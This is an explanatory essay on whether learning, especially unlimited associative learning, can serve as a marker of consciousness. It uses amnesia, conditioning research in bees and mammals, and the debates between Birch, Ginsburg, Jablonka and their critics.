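# Learning and consciousness: how they come apart, and what that means for testing markers of consciousness

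## What has to be told apart: architecture, learning capacity and performance

Researchers cannot directly observe another creature's experiences. They can ask adults who can talk, but with animals, infants and patients who cannot answer, they look for markers, which are observable features that raise the probability of consciousness. Learning is an old candidate. George Romanes, an evolutionary biologist, proposed a link between learning and consciousness in 1883, as Jonathan Birch (2019) notes in his essay review *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*. A much-discussed recent proposal treats unlimited associative learning (UAL), an open-ended kind of learning about new and complex stimuli, as evidence of experience. Using learning as a marker is difficult because some people are plainly conscious but learn very little, and some learning seems to happen without awareness.

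A woman with dense amnesia can hold a conversation, complain of a toothache and enjoy a song on the radio, though a little later she remembers none of it. Nobody doubts that her tooth hurts. After many repetitions of a tone, a short silence and a puff of air to the eye, most people blink before the puff arrives, but she may never do so. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, cite evidence that this kind of learning is impaired in humans, rabbits and rats by damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that new memories depend on.

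Honeybees can learn something comparable. *Trace conditioning in insects* (Dylla, Galili and colleagues, 2013) reviews experiments in which bees smelled an odour for half a second, waited 5.5 seconds and then got sugar. The bees came to extend the proboscis at the odour alone. The comparison is loose because the stimuli and responses differ, but a tester who judged consciousness by the scores alone would rank the bee above the woman.

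### Four questions that the word "awareness" runs together

Being conscious here means having subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be in the state. Birch gives the example of a dog chasing a ball. Physics describes how both move across the field, but the chase feels like something only to the dog. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, use "sentience" as a synonym, as is usual in debates about learning markers. Some writers on animal welfare use the word more narrowly. Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of the evidence on pain in fish, reserve it for felt emotions such as pain, and they point out that evidence of visual experience does little or nothing to show whether an animal can suffer.

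Even once the meaning of "conscious" is fixed, three questions are easy to confuse. The first is whether a creature can be conscious at all. For a healthy human the answer is yes, even during sleep. The second is whether it is conscious now, and for the same human in deep, dreamless sleep the answer is presumably no. Mason and Lavery describe this as the difference between consciousness as a trait and as a reversible state, and they add that the state comes in degrees. The third is whether the creature experiences a particular stimulus. If an experimenter flashes a picture and immediately covers it with a pattern, a procedure called masking, a wide-awake viewer will report seeing only the pattern. People with blindsight, a condition that follows damage to the visual parts of the brain, report no sight in one region of the visual field, although their brains still do some unconscious processing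 of what appears there.

If a creature experiences a tone, it is conscious now, and if it is conscious now, it is capable of consciousness. The reverse does not hold, because a conscious viewer can miss a masked picture, and a person who is unconscious tonight is still capable of consciousness.

Contingency awareness is a separate concept, which means knowing, and being able to report, that one stimulus predicts another. An office worker may hear the lift chime forty times a day and feel a draught a few seconds after each chime, yet never notice that the two go together. She is conscious throughout and experiences both, and lacks only the knowledge that they are related.

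The literature on conditioning often uses "awareness" both for knowing how stimuli are related (contingency awareness) and for having conscious experience. Dylla and colleagues write that awareness can play a role in human trace conditioning, then cite learning in sleepers and in patients in a vegetative state as a challenge. The challenge is fair, since someone asleep presumably lacks both contingency awareness and waking experience. But the original finding, if it holds, links learning to knowledge of the relation between stimuli. It does not by itself show that people who fail to learn had no experience of the stimuli.

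### The kinds of learning

Habituation is the simplest form of learning, in which a response to a repeated, harmless stimulus fades. Someone who moves into a flat beside a railway line, for example, stops waking at the trains after a few weeks, without having learned that the trains predict anything. In *The learning-consciousness connection*, a reply to nine commentaries on their proposal, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021) say there is evidence of habituation in single-celled organisms such as ciliates. Habituation is therefore a poor marker of consciousness for anyone unwilling to credit single cells with experience.

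*The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* defines associative learning as the formation of an if-then association. In classical conditioning, the association is between a signal and an event that already provokes a response. For example, when a buzzer repeatedly comes before food, the buzzer alone eventually causes salivation. In instrumental conditioning, the association is between an action and its outcome, such as pressing a lever and receiving food.

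Classical conditioning takes two forms, which differ in timing. In delay conditioning, the signal is still present when the event begins. A dentist's drill whines before and while it touches the tooth, and patients learn to tense at the whine. In trace conditioning, the signal ends some time before the event begins. A flash of lightning is over before the thunder arrives, and a frightened child learns to cover her ears at the flash. The name refers to the trace of the signal that the brain has to retain. Pavlov reported trace conditioning in 1927, in dogs that heard a whistle and got food several minutes later. The longer the interval they had learned, the longer the dogs waited before salivating, so they had apparently learned the timing as well as the association.

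In the studies that Dylla and colleagues review, honeybees learned less well across a gap than without one, even after as many as 19 training trials. Fruit flies in a different apparatus did equally well on both tasks, so the bees' shortfall may come from the procedure.

Four further kinds of learning build on these. In second-order conditioning, a signal gains its meaning from another signal that the learner already knows. A dog that knows the lead means a walk starts running to the door when it hears the creak of the drawer where the lead is kept. In a laboratory version, the experimenter pairs the creak with the lead but never with the walk. Learning about compound stimuli means responding to a combination of features. A child learns to keep away from things that are black, yellow and buzzing, although most black things, yellow things and buzzing things are harmless. In reversal learning,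 two cues swap meanings and the learner must adjust. A pedestrian who moves from Paris to London must learn that the nearest cars now come from the right.

As an example of outcome devaluation, suppose someone goes to a certain restaurant for its prawns. One day prawns from a supermarket make her ill, and she stops going to the restaurant, although she has never had a bad meal there. Her behaviour changes because she has some representation of what the visit would bring, and that outcome has lost its value. Someone acting purely from habit would keep going until the restaurant's own prawns put her off.

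UAL combines these more demanding abilities. Birch observed in 2019 that honeybees had shown learning about new, compound visual stimuli and, separately, second-order conditioning with odours, but that nobody had looked for second-order conditioning with new, compound stimuli in bees. The separate results do not yet show that bees can combine these abilities.

### Two kinds of long-term memory

*Conscious and Unconscious Memory Systems* (Squire and Dede, 2015) divides long-term memory into a declarative kind and several non-declarative kinds. Declarative memory includes episodic memory, of events in one's own life, and semantic memory, of general facts such as the names of capital cities. Acquiring it depends on the hippocampus and nearby cortex. Non-declarative memory includes habits, skills, priming (a change in one's response to something after earlier exposure to it) and simple forms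 of conditioning. These depend on various other structures, including the cerebellum, the striatum and the amygdala.

According to *Behavioral Signatures of Memory Resources for Language*, declarative learning can happen on a single occasion, and a person can then use what she has learned flexibly and deliberately. Non-declarative learning is slow and shows only as a change in behaviour. The best-known illustration of the difference is H.M., a patient who at 27 had parts of both temporal lobes removed to treat epilepsy. *Learning to remember*, a review of how episodic memory develops, reports that the operation left him severely amnesic for new experiences but still able to learn to draw from a mirror.

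Psychologists often call declarative memory "conscious memory" and other kinds "unconscious memory". These labels can mislead, because they describe whether a person can call a memory to mind or only shows it in what she does, not what she experienced while the memory was forming. Someone practising mirror drawing sees the page, feels the pencil and may well get annoyed, even though the skill she is learning counts as "unconscious memory". *Consciousness and memory*, a short comment from 1992, rightly distinguishes the immediate feeling of awareness, which is possible for patients with Korsakoff's syndrome (an amnesia that usually follows severe vitamin deficiency), from the later episodic memory of having been aware. It criticises the lack of precise information separating the two.

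The memory systems also explain why delay and trace conditioning differ in the amnesic woman. Franklin and Grossberg (2016) report in *A neural model of normal and abnormal learning and memory consolidation* that, in eyeblink experiments, delay conditioning needs the cerebellum and typically survives damage to the hippocampus, while trace conditioning typically needs the hippocampus as well. But even delay conditioning may require the hippocampus if the puff comes long enough after the start of the tone, perhaps because the task has become harder.

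### Architecture, capacity, performance

When the woman with amnesia fails a test, distinguishing three levels helps to identify what has failed. Architecture is the organisation of connected processing units for perception, memory, value and action that makes a kind of learning possible. Learning capacity is what a creature could learn given time, opportunity and an intact memory store. Learning performance is what observers see it learn in a particular test.

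Birch and colleagues drew a minimal version of such an architecture in their 2021 reply. A central association unit has two-way connections to units that process sensory information, movement, memory and value. They claim that this organisation suffices for conscious experience, and they treat UAL as evidence that it is present. A tester observes only performance, and has to infer capacity from performance, architecture from capacity, and experience from architecture.

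Practice can improve performance without any plausible change in architecture. In one study that Dylla and colleagues describe, honeybees could learn across a long interval in a single trial only after they had completed one trial with a shorter interval. Anyone who had tested only naive bees would have attributed their failure to learn to the bee's brain.

Too little experience, then, can break the chain in any creature that is new to the world or to the task. Lack of motivation can also break it. *Parallel Olfactory Processing in the Honey Bee Brain* describes giving bees five pairings of an odour with sugar, ten minutes apart. The analysis excluded any bee that did not respond to the sugar itself, because it was not motivated enough. Excluding such a bee is better than scoring it as a failure, since it might have learned nothing or might have learned but not been hungry. Paralysis hides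 learning more completely, because someone who cannot move her eyelids cannot blink at a tone, whatever she has learned about it.

Sleep and sedation are harder to interpret, because they can affect experience and learning at once. Dreamless sleep leaves the architecture in place but, as far as anyone can tell, stops the experience it could support. Birch and colleagues make this point about development when they say that a being may have the brain structures that implement UAL without manifesting its capacity for consciousness at that moment. Sedation might also stop experience, or it might block memory storage while experience continues, and the learning score would be the same in both cases.

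A damaged memory store is the hardest case to classify. On the definition above, an amnesic patient keeps her learning capacity, since that is what she could learn with an intact store, but loses performance. However, Jablonka and Ginsburg list a dedicated memory subsystem as part of the architecture, and they suggest that in early vertebrates a single unit served as both event memory and the central hub. If the store belongs to the architecture, the patient is conscious even though her architecture is incomplete. This is compatible with the claim that the full architecture is sufficient for consciousness, because less complete systems could also be conscious. But it is then not enough to defend the marker by saying that the patient has lost only her memory and that her architecture is intact. A defender also has to specify which parts of the architecture experience depends on and show that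 the patient still has them.

Immature memory raises a similar problem. Birch and colleagues note that perceptual binding (the joining of separate features into one object) and selective attention may develop before UAL does, because UAL also involves long-term memory. Behm, Turk-Browne and Kibbe (2025), in *The ubiquity of episodic-like memory during infancy*, argue that infants may have at least basic episodic-like memory, so we should not infer that infants store no memories just because adults remember nothing of their first years.

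### What each combination would show

Crossing consciousness with learning gives four possible cases, and they differ a good deal in how much they tell a tester.

| | Learns in the test | Does not learn in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious | Fits the marker, but weakly. Many features accompany consciousness in humans without having anything to do with it. | A false negative. Refutes the claim that consciousness requires this learning. Leaves a positive marker standing, but shows that a fail is poor evidence of absence. |
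| Not conscious | A false positive. Counts directly against the marker, provided that the learning is of the kind the marker specifies. | Fits the marker. Useful as a control, since a marker that everything passes is worthless. |

Healthy adults belong in the top left cell, but critics of UAL argue that this proves little. Masciari and Carruthers, two of the commentators Birch and colleagues answered in 2021, accept that all the abilities on the UAL list accompany consciousness in humans. But they doubt that each of those abilities helps to explain consciousness, or that simpler versions of them would still be enough for it.

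The case in the top right cell is a weaker objection to UAL as a marker of consciousness than it seems. UAL's defenders take its presence as evidence of consciousness, but they don't take its absence as evidence against it. A conscious person who fails the test is therefore not a counterexample to their view, although she is a counterexample to using the test to rule consciousness out.

The row labels must use "conscious" in the same sense across the whole table. Suppose that an awake volunteer learns something about a masked picture. She belongs in the bottom left cell if the labels refer to experience of the picture, but in the top left if they refer to whether she is conscious at all. Her result would be evidence that this kind of learning can proceed without experience of the stimulus. It would not show that a creature with no experience of anything could do the same, since everything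 else in her conscious brain was running at the time. This matters for UAL because Birch and colleagues stated its central prediction in 2020 in terms of stimuli, predicting that experience of a stimulus and its availability for UAL should be present or absent together. But people want to use the marker on whole creatures, such as bees or octopuses.

### Dissociations, and why one half is harder to establish

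A dissociation is a case in which one of two capacities is present and the other is absent or badly impaired. Hippocampal damage that impairs trace conditioning but spares delay conditioning is a single dissociation. The two kinds of learning may rely on separate systems, but the same pattern could arise from damage to a shared system if trace conditioning is harder, because the damage would impair the harder task first. Dylla and colleagues report a suspicion in the literature that the hippocampus may matter because the task is complex, regardless of the gap between the stimuli.

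The standard remedy is a double dissociation, which adds the opposite case, where some other damage impairs delay conditioning but spares trace conditioning. Difficulty alone cannot explain both cases. There is a hint of this in fruit flies, which need the enzyme Rutabaga adenylyl cyclase for delay conditioning but not for trace conditioning. However, this evidence comes from flies with a genetic defect, while the evidence for the other case comes from mammals with lesions. A proper double dissociation would show both in the same species on comparable tasks.

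The same reasoning applies to consciousness and learning. People with amnesia have experiences but lack a certain kind of learning. This alone doesn't show whether that learning needs experience, because it might require both experience and an intact memory store. Losing the store would then remove the learning but leave the experience. If the same kind of learning also occurred without experience, neither would need the other, and the claim that this learning is a marker of consciousness would have to be weakened. Birch has suggested one weaker claim, that experience might still make the learning faster or more reliable.

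The condition "for the same kind" is easy to overlook. Experience without trace conditioning and delay conditioning without experience are two single dissociations, because they involve different kinds of learning. Defenders of UAL expect delay conditioning without experience. They predict that masking a stimulus will abolish trace conditioning to it but may leave delay conditioning possible.

It is also easier to show that someone does not learn than that she is not conscious. To test learning, an experimenter counts her blinks over a series of trials, compares them with the blinks of people who got the same tones and puffs in random order, and publishes the recordings. The finding holds only for that test and that number of trials, but anyone can check it. No such recording shows that she is not conscious. Birch and colleagues say that researchers can independently verify, through verbal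 report, that a stimulus was consciously experienced only in humans. Even in humans, a report can verify that there was an experience, but a missing report doesn't verify that there was none. The experience may have been too faint to mention, the person may have forgotten it before anyone asked, or she may have been unable to speak.

Researchers who need subjects without consciousness therefore have to assume that certain subjects lack it. Mason and Lavery use organisms without a nervous system, such as plants and protozoa; spinal cords cut off from the brain; mammals and birds without a cerebrum; and humans who are anaesthetised, asleep or exposed to stimuli that they report they cannot detect. They state the assumption behind each choice. They acknowledge that not everyone accepts that consciousness requires a nervous system, or that mammals and birds need a cerebrum for it, and that people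 who report no awareness may still have a little. An apparent case of learning without consciousness is only as strong as the assumption that its subject is not conscious, whereas the woman with amnesia can report her experience by saying that her tooth hurts.

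## Stating what a learning marker claims: the case of unlimited associative learning

Unlimited associative learning (UAL) is the most fully developed learning marker of consciousness. A tester has to state the claim about it exactly before checking that claim against people who are conscious but learn poorly. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have worked on UAL for about two decades, partly with Jonathan Birch, and the claim has changed in that time. Its structure comes from research on the origin of life.

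### The model: a marker for life

Biologists disagree about what life is, but many accept a list of capacities that together would be enough for it. Tibor Gánti, a Hungarian chemist, listed eight: a boundary, metabolism, stability, stored information, regulation of internal conditions, growth, reproduction and death. As Jablonka and Ginsburg recount, he then designed the chemoton, a model of a minimal living thing in which a metabolism, a membrane and an information system interact to produce all eight. He also wanted a single capacity that researchers could look for and that nothing could have on its own without the whole list. He chose unlimited heredity, the ability to found lineages that vary in open-ended ways. Even a strand of 100 DNA letters has about 10^60 possible sequences, far more than real lineages could ever try.

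Birch and colleagues set this out as a general method in 2020. Researchers first agree on a set of capacities that suffices for being alive, or for being conscious. They then look for a transition marker, a single property that requires all of those capacities. If an ancient animal had the marker, evolution had completed the transition by the time that animal lived, and possibly earlier. Fluent language would be a safe marker of consciousness under this method, but it wouldn't help date the origin of consciousness, which is widely accepted to be older than language.

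Viruses are an apparent counterexample, because they have unlimited heredity but many biologists deny that they are alive. Birch and colleagues answer that viruses can copy themselves only inside living hosts, so a world could not contain viruses and nothing else. They distinguish original cases of the marker from derived ones, and give the same reply about artificial systems that learn. This reply preserves the claim about history but limits what the marker shows about an individual. Unlimited heredity in a virus shows that life exists somewhere, but not that the virus is alive. To draw a conclusion about a particular learner, a tester also needs to know that its learning is an original case, as it is in animals that evolved it.

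The analogy also covers the conscious person who cannot learn. In *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* (2016), Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka compare such a person to a cell without its nucleus, which has lost its system of heredity but is still alive because most of its other systems work.

### From five features of learning to eight hallmarks

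Ginsburg and Jablonka intend UAL to be a marker of consciousness, as unlimited heredity is a marker of life. Like unlimited heredity, UAL is open-ended, but within one lifetime. An animal that can tell apart ten colours, ten shapes and ten smells can encounter 1,000 combinations of a colour, a shape and a smell, and almost a billion sequences of three different combinations.

In 2020 Birch and colleagues listed five features of UAL, and a fox that feeds from dustbins could show all of them. The fox learns that a green bin with a broken lid and a smell of fish holds food, although none of these cues predicts food on its own (compound stimuli). It did not respond to such bins before learning this (novel stimuli). It then learns that a rattling gate means someone is putting this bin out (second-order conditioning), even when the rattle stops a while before the bin appears (trace conditioning).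 When the food later makes it ill, it soon stops coming to the rattle (flexible revaluation).

According to Birch and colleagues, these features form a natural cluster, meaning they share mechanisms and tend to occur together. Their argument is about what an animal needs in a realistic environment, not about one feature logically implying another. If a hedge hides most of the bin, the fox has to fill in the rest from the visible corner, and learning what else goes with that corner is already close to second-order conditioning. To tell two similar bins apart, the fox has to keep the first in mind while it inspects the second, and it needs the same ability to learn across a gap. Food sources change quickly, so none of this would help for long if the fox could not revise the values it had learned.

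They then argue that this learning needs eight capacities, which they call the hallmarks of consciousness.

| Hallmark | What it means | Why UAL would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Global accessibility and broadcast | Information from perception, memory and evaluation comes together and goes back out to those systems | To combine information from several senses |
| Binding and differentiation | Perceiving a blue box, and not just blueness and boxness | To build compound stimuli |
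| Selective attention and exclusion | Some stimuli stand out and others fade | To pick a stimulus out from its background |
| Intentionality | Representing the world and one's own body | To store links between things, which first requires representing them |
| Integration over time | Combining information from different moments | To learn chains of associations |
| An evaluative system | Treating things as good or bad | To learn from reward and punishment |
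| Agency and embodiment | Choosing actions and carrying them out with a body | To link actions with their outcomes |
| Self/other registration | Distinguishing the effects of one's own movements from outside events | To avoid confusing the two while learning |

The argument's first premise is that, in a living organism, UAL requires at least a basic form of all eight hallmarks. The second is that all eight together are enough for experience, given the actual laws of nature. If both premises are true, an organism with UAL is capable of experience. They imply nothing about organisms without UAL.

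Neither premise is certain, and it is less certain still that both are true. Someone who is 80% confident of each premise and regards them as independent should be only 64% confident of both. The second premise rests mainly on agreement among researchers. Birch and colleagues reason that the longer and more demanding the list is, the more people will accept it as sufficient, whatever they believe is necessary. Even a panpsychist, who thinks that all matter has some experience, could accept it.

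### One learning episode, unit by unit

A list of the eight features does not explain how they work together. Brown, LeDoux and Rosenthal complained in *The Extra Ingredient* that the features have almost nothing to do with one another. Birch and colleagues responded in 2021 with their minimal architecture for UAL. It has five units (sensory, motor, memory, value and central association), which also appear in a more detailed diagram from 2016. Bronfman and colleagues explain that diagram with the example of an animal that comes across a hard, black ball shortly before it gets food.

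The motor unit acts first, because the animal has to explore the ball by moving its eyes over it and touching it. The motor unit also sends a copy of each command, so that the animal can discount the changes in sensation that its own movements cause. The same process explains why a room doesn't seem to spin when a person turns their head.

The sensory unit receives separate signals about blackness, roundness and hardness and combines them into one object. It does this partly by comparing the signals with expectations that draw on the memory unit's record of earlier encounters.

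When the food arrives, the value unit registers it as a reward and prompts the motor unit to produce a response, such as biting. The strength of the reward depends on the state of the animal's body, just as water is more rewarding to a thirsty animal.

The central association unit combines all this into an updated model of the situation. It computes the prediction error, λ − V, where λ is the reward the animal received and V is the reward it expected. The link between the ball and the response then grows in proportion to this error. Suppose the reward is 1 and each pairing of ball and food reduces the error by 30%. At the first pairing the animal expects nothing, so the error is 1 and the expectation rises to 0.3. At the second, the error is 0.7 and the expectation rises to 0.51. The third raises it to about 0.66. Once the expected reward equals the reward received, the error is zero and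 learning stops.

The memory unit stores a trace of the episode. When the animal next meets a hard, black ball, the trace primes the connection between the sensory and motor units, and the animal responds before any food appears.

A learning score reflects only this last step. Suppose the memory unit could keep a record of the ball for several seconds but had lost it by the next day. On the first day, the animal would still combine the ball's features, value the food and register that the food was unexpected. If experience depends on that activity, a tester who measured only the response on the second day would miss the experience.

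The 2016 diagram leaves out second-order conditioning and learning across a gap in time, although Bronfman and colleagues say the model can easily account for second-order conditioning. The diagram's units are functions, and different units may share brain tissue. Bronfman and colleagues assign memory for compound patterns in vertebrates to the hippocampus, the cortex, the basal ganglia and the cerebellum, among other structures, so damage to the hippocampus would remove only part of the memory unit.

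The 2021 architecture closely resembles a global workspace, a central system that receives information from specialised parts of the brain and broadcasts it back to them. According to global workspace theory, this broadcast makes information conscious. Unlike some versions of the theory, the architecture has no separate networks for attention. Birch and colleagues also treat verbal report and rational planning as optional additions, which infants, adults in a minimally conscious state and most animals lack. If these abilities were essential, the marker could not be used to test anyone who can't talk.

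### How the claim has changed

In 2016, Bronfman and colleagues listed seven characteristics of minimal consciousness and called them "individually necessary and jointly sufficient". By 2020 the list had eight hallmarks, and Birch and colleagues claimed only that all eight together were sufficient. The list of learning features also changed, though Birch reports that Ginsburg and Jablonka's 2019 book, *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul*, had the same three as the 2016 paper.

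| Version | Characteristics of consciousness | Learning features | A conscious person who fails the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Seven, each necessary and together sufficient | Three: compound stimuli, novel stimuli, second-order conditioning | Possible, but she must have all seven characteristics |
| 2020 | Eight, together sufficient | Five: the earlier three, trace conditioning, flexible revaluation | Possible, even if she lacks some of the hallmarks |
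| 2025 | Eight, together sufficient | Four: novel and compound stimuli now form one item | Normal in early life, before memories have accumulated |

All of these versions allow that a conscious person may fail a test for UAL. Bronfman and colleagues already called UAL a positive marker, and said that newborns and children with hydranencephaly, who are born without most of the cerebral hemispheres, can be sentient without it. The versions differ over what else must be true of such a person. Suppose that a patient completely lost the ability to bind features, so that she saw colours and shapes but never a coloured shape. On the 2016 view she could not be conscious, so her report of seeing colours would refute the theory. The 2020 view is consistent with her being conscious, because it makes no claim about people who lack a hallmark.

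The choice of learning features also matters for testing. The woman with amnesia who never blinks at the tone has failed trace conditioning, which is a defining feature of UAL in 2020 and 2025 but not in 2016 or 2019. An animal that could do second-order conditioning with novel, compound stimuli, but could not learn across a time gap between stimuli, would have UAL under the earlier definition but not the later one.

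Jablonka and Ginsburg sometimes claim more than sufficiency. In 2025 they wrote that the processes behind the eight capacities constitute minimal experience, and they compared the world before UAL to a forest in which a falling tree makes no sound. A positive marker can't support that comparison, because it can show only that experience existed by the time UAL did. An earlier, simpler kind of experience would have left no trace in this sort of learning.

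### Why a baby need not pass

In November 2025, Jablonka and Ginsburg wrote that "UAL is an ETM, not an ontogenetic developmental marker, of consciousness", where ETM stands for evolutionary transition marker. UAL helps to date when consciousness appeared in a lineage. A child could be conscious before showing UAL, so the age at which UAL first appears does not date the child's first experience.

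Their reason depends on the difference between working memory, which can hold a phone number for a few seconds, and stored memories. They think experience requires percepts, values and actions to come together, which takes working memory. A newborn's active brain can already do this, they say, because it has an architecture that evolved through selection for UAL. But to show UAL in its behaviour, a baby has to discriminate between complex patterns, sort them and evaluate them, which takes stored memories. A baby can therefore feel hungry long before it could pass a test for UAL.

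They apply the same idea to reflexes. A person feels her knee jerk when the signal reaches her active brain, but the reflex doesn't need the brain and still works in people whose spinal cord has been severed from it. So experience depends on whether information reaches the right kind of brain while that brain is active, whether or not the behaviour depends on the brain.

This is a coherent account of why babies would fail, but their failure is not evidence for it. The claims that newborns have the architecture and that it is already active are about their brains, and need support from other evidence. For example, Bronfman and colleagues say that children with hydranencephaly have the mechanisms supporting UAL, yet they also list the cortex among the structures that integrate and store patterns in vertebrates. Their position therefore requires other structures, such as the midbrain, to integrate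 and store patterns well enough to support UAL in these children.

Jablonka and Ginsburg offer their 2025 account as one of development, so applying it to amnesia is an inference. It seems to fit, since a person with amnesia can often hold something in mind for a few seconds without being able to store it. There is also no good reason to attribute a view on amnesia to their 2019 book. *The evolution of sensitive soul* (2019), their own short summary, describes UAL as a marker from which researchers can work back to a minimally conscious system. *Unlimited associative learning*, a post in a blogger's series on the book, also attributes to it the claim that animals may be conscious but incapable of UAL because of "injury, pathology, or immaturity", while healthy adults of the same species should be capable of it. Amnesia would count as injury or pathology, but the blogger doesn't mention it.

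If the blogger's account is right, the best subjects for a UAL test are healthy adults. If several adult rats passed, that would support the claim that rats have the architecture. To apply that result to a newborn or injured rat, a tester would need evidence that that rat's architecture is intact and active.

### Predictions that can fail

Several of the eleven predictions that Birch and colleagues made in 2020 follow from the claim that the features of unlimited associative learning form a cluster. If they do, a species that has one feature should be more likely to have the others, and developing one feature should help a young animal develop the rest. Damage should also affect the features together. For example, since hippocampal damage impairs trace conditioning, it should to some extent impair second-order conditioning and discrimination between novel, compound stimuli, though more limited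 learning may survive.

A patient who had lost trace conditioning entirely, but who did everything else on the list as well as healthy people, would count against the cluster. But the prediction is easy to satisfy, because "to some extent" sets no minimum. A 5% drop would be enough, and many kinds of brain damage can cause a small drop on any difficult task. A stricter test would set the size of the required drop in advance and compare the patient's drop with any drop on equally difficult tasks outside the cluster.

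Their most important prediction is that experience of a stimulus and its accessibility to UAL should "come and go together". This implies that a stimulus is available for UAL only if the person experiences it, and that every stimulus she experiences is available for UAL. The marker needs only the first claim. The second does not follow from the claim that the hallmarks are sufficient, because if experience could arise without the full set of mechanisms, a person might experience a stimulus that never reached them. The prediction therefore assumes that those mechanisms are necessary for experience, at least in humans.

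The woman with amnesia hears the tone and can say so, but she does not learn what it predicts. Whether this makes her a counterexample depends on what "accessible" means. If it means that she would learn about the tone given enough trials, she is a counterexample. If it means that the tone reaches the mechanisms that make UAL possible, she may not be, because the learning could still fail at storage. The second meaning fits the 2025 account better, but a tester would then need evidence other than learning that the tone had reached those mechanisms.

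Birch and colleagues want to test the prediction in people who can report their experiences. They expect masking to abolish rapid revaluation and discrimination between novel compounds, as well as trace conditioning. They expect the same when distraction hides a stimulus or when the stimulus falls in the blind region of someone with blindsight. They also predict that any brain activity found to indicate experience of a stimulus will indicate that the stimulus is accessible to UAL, so they need not choose between rival theories about which activity that is.

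### Whether evidence can still count against it

Failures to learn are easier to explain away if the claim is about architecture rather than performance. A defender can say that a baby fails because its memories have not accumulated, that a patient fails because her memory store is damaged, and that a fish may not have been hungry. As long as learning is the only evidence for the architecture, the defender can keep adding such explanations. But failures to learn never counted against the claim that UAL is sufficient evidence of consciousness. To refute that claim, a study would have to show UAL without conscious experience.

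The clearest evidence against the claim that unlimited associative learning (UAL) requires experience of the stimuli would be a demonstration of UAL with stimuli that people did not experience. Birch acknowledged in 2019 that such a demonstration would refute the claim. He also noted that no experiment had convincingly shown this kind of learning, and that nobody had looked for it directly.

It is less clear how much of UAL such an experiment would have to show. In 2020, Birch and colleagues predicted that each demanding form of learning would fail when the stimulus was hidden. In 2021, they replied to Montemayor, who had argued that a set of attentional abilities explains UAL and can operate unconsciously. They said that they had seen no evidence of the whole package occurring unconsciously, but the studies they cited in support were ones in which a single element, such as first-order trace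 conditioning or reversal learning, seemed to require experience. If evidence about a single element can count for the theory, it should also be able to count against it. Testers should therefore use the 2020 predictions, which would be wrong if an unexperienced stimulus produced clear trace conditioning.

Evidence could also show that UAL does not require the architecture. Researchers might find an evolved animal that shows all five kinds of learning but has no central association unit and no two-way connections in its nervous system. Finding UAL in another species would then be much weaker evidence of experience.

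The link between architecture and experience is the hardest to test, because researchers need signs of the architecture that don't depend on long-term learning. In other commentaries, Godfrey-Smith recommended studying how active animals respond to events in real time and whether they distinguish sensations they cause from those they don't, and Irvine proposed an additional marker, goal-directed action guided by a representation of oneself in space. Birch and colleagues resisted tying consciousness to elaborate spatial representation, since an animal might experience smells and touches without it. But they agreed that a creature with the architecture can use it for more than UAL.

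That concession makes the theory easier to test. Someone with amnesia could show that she binds colour and shape into one object when she first sees it, even if she remembers nothing of it afterwards. If researchers found all eight hallmarks operating together in an awake adult who sincerely denied any experience, that would be strong evidence against the claim of sufficiency, although the adult's report might be mistaken.

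Mallatt was largely sympathetic but wanted a bolder theory. He suggested that an animal without integrated internal maps of the world and its own body is not a serious candidate for consciousness. Birch and colleagues declined to infer from any missing component that an animal lacks consciousness, because they thought that staying neutral would help to build a consensus. Their neutrality also makes their theory harder to refute, since a conscious patient without such maps would be a counterexample only to Mallatt's claim.

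### The objection that a higher-order ingredient is missing

Brown and colleagues reject the claim that the eight hallmarks are sufficient for consciousness. They defend a higher-order theory, according to which a mental state is conscious only if the person is suitably aware of being in it. On this theory, a creature could have every hallmark and learn in every way on the UAL list without experiencing anything.

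They argue that someone who perceives a word subliminally is unaware of perceiving it and will sincerely deny that she did. They conclude that when she perceives it consciously, she must be aware of perceiving it. They add that experimenters identify conscious states through reports, and that people can report only states they are aware of. In their view, this awareness is part of the ordinary idea of a conscious state, so it is wrong to call it an extra ingredient.

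The conclusion does not follow from subliminal perception alone. People who are asleep don't hold conversations, but that doesn't show that being awake requires holding one. Perhaps a person needs awareness of her own state to report an experience, but not to have one. Still, something has to distinguish conscious perception from subliminal perception, and higher-order theorists offer an account of the difference.

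Brown and colleagues also examine each hallmark separately. They say that peripheral vision can be conscious without being globally accessible, while binding and selective attention can occur unconsciously. The cerebellum integrates signals over time, and an immune response distinguishes self from other. At most, this shows that no hallmark is sufficient alone, and Birch and colleagues never claimed that any was. Brown and colleagues accept that the eight might be sufficient together, but object that nobody has given a reason to think so. That is a fair criticism of the 2020 paper, which relied on a consensus that Brown and colleagues don't share.

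In reply, Birch and colleagues pose a dilemma for theories on which the awareness is an actual thought. Suppose a woman sees a blue sky but has the higher-order thought that she is seeing a red one. If her experience is of blue, her thought makes no difference to its content, and it is unclear why she needs the thought. If her experience is of red, her thought determines its content, but thoughts seem too coarse to do this because people can see far more shades than they have concepts for. One theory may avoid the dilemma by treating the higher-order state as a tag that marks a perception as reliable without changing its content, but Birch and colleagues doubt that such a view is really higher-order.

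The first half of the dilemma is not decisive, because higher-order awareness could be necessary for an experience without determining what it is like, just as a screen needs a power supply that doesn't determine the picture. If Brown and colleagues are right, UAL may produce false positives, such as a bee that passes every test and feels nothing. The woman with amnesia is not a problem for their view, because she is aware of her toothache and can report it.

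### The objection that the parts may be too simple

Masciari and Carruthers (2021), in *Perceptual awareness or phenomenal consciousness?*, argue that the UAL project is "worthy but dull" if it is not about subjective experience, and begs the question if it is. Birch and colleagues say that it plainly is about subjective experience, so they have to answer the charge of begging the question.

The charge rests partly on their doubt that every hallmark helps to explain consciousness. The philosopher Ned Block, for example, denies that a state becomes conscious by entering the global workspace. Birch and colleagues reply that Block links experience to a fragile form of short-term memory, which any system with all eight hallmarks would also have. He could therefore accept that the hallmarks are jointly sufficient for consciousness while still denying that the global workspace explains it. This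 reply works well for rival theories that require less than the full list, but not for higher-order theories, which require more.

Their doubt about simpler forms of the hallmarks is harder to answer, because it reveals a gap between the two premises of the argument from UAL. UAL requires only some basic form of each hallmark, but the claim that the hallmarks are sufficient for consciousness is most convincing for the forms that humans have.

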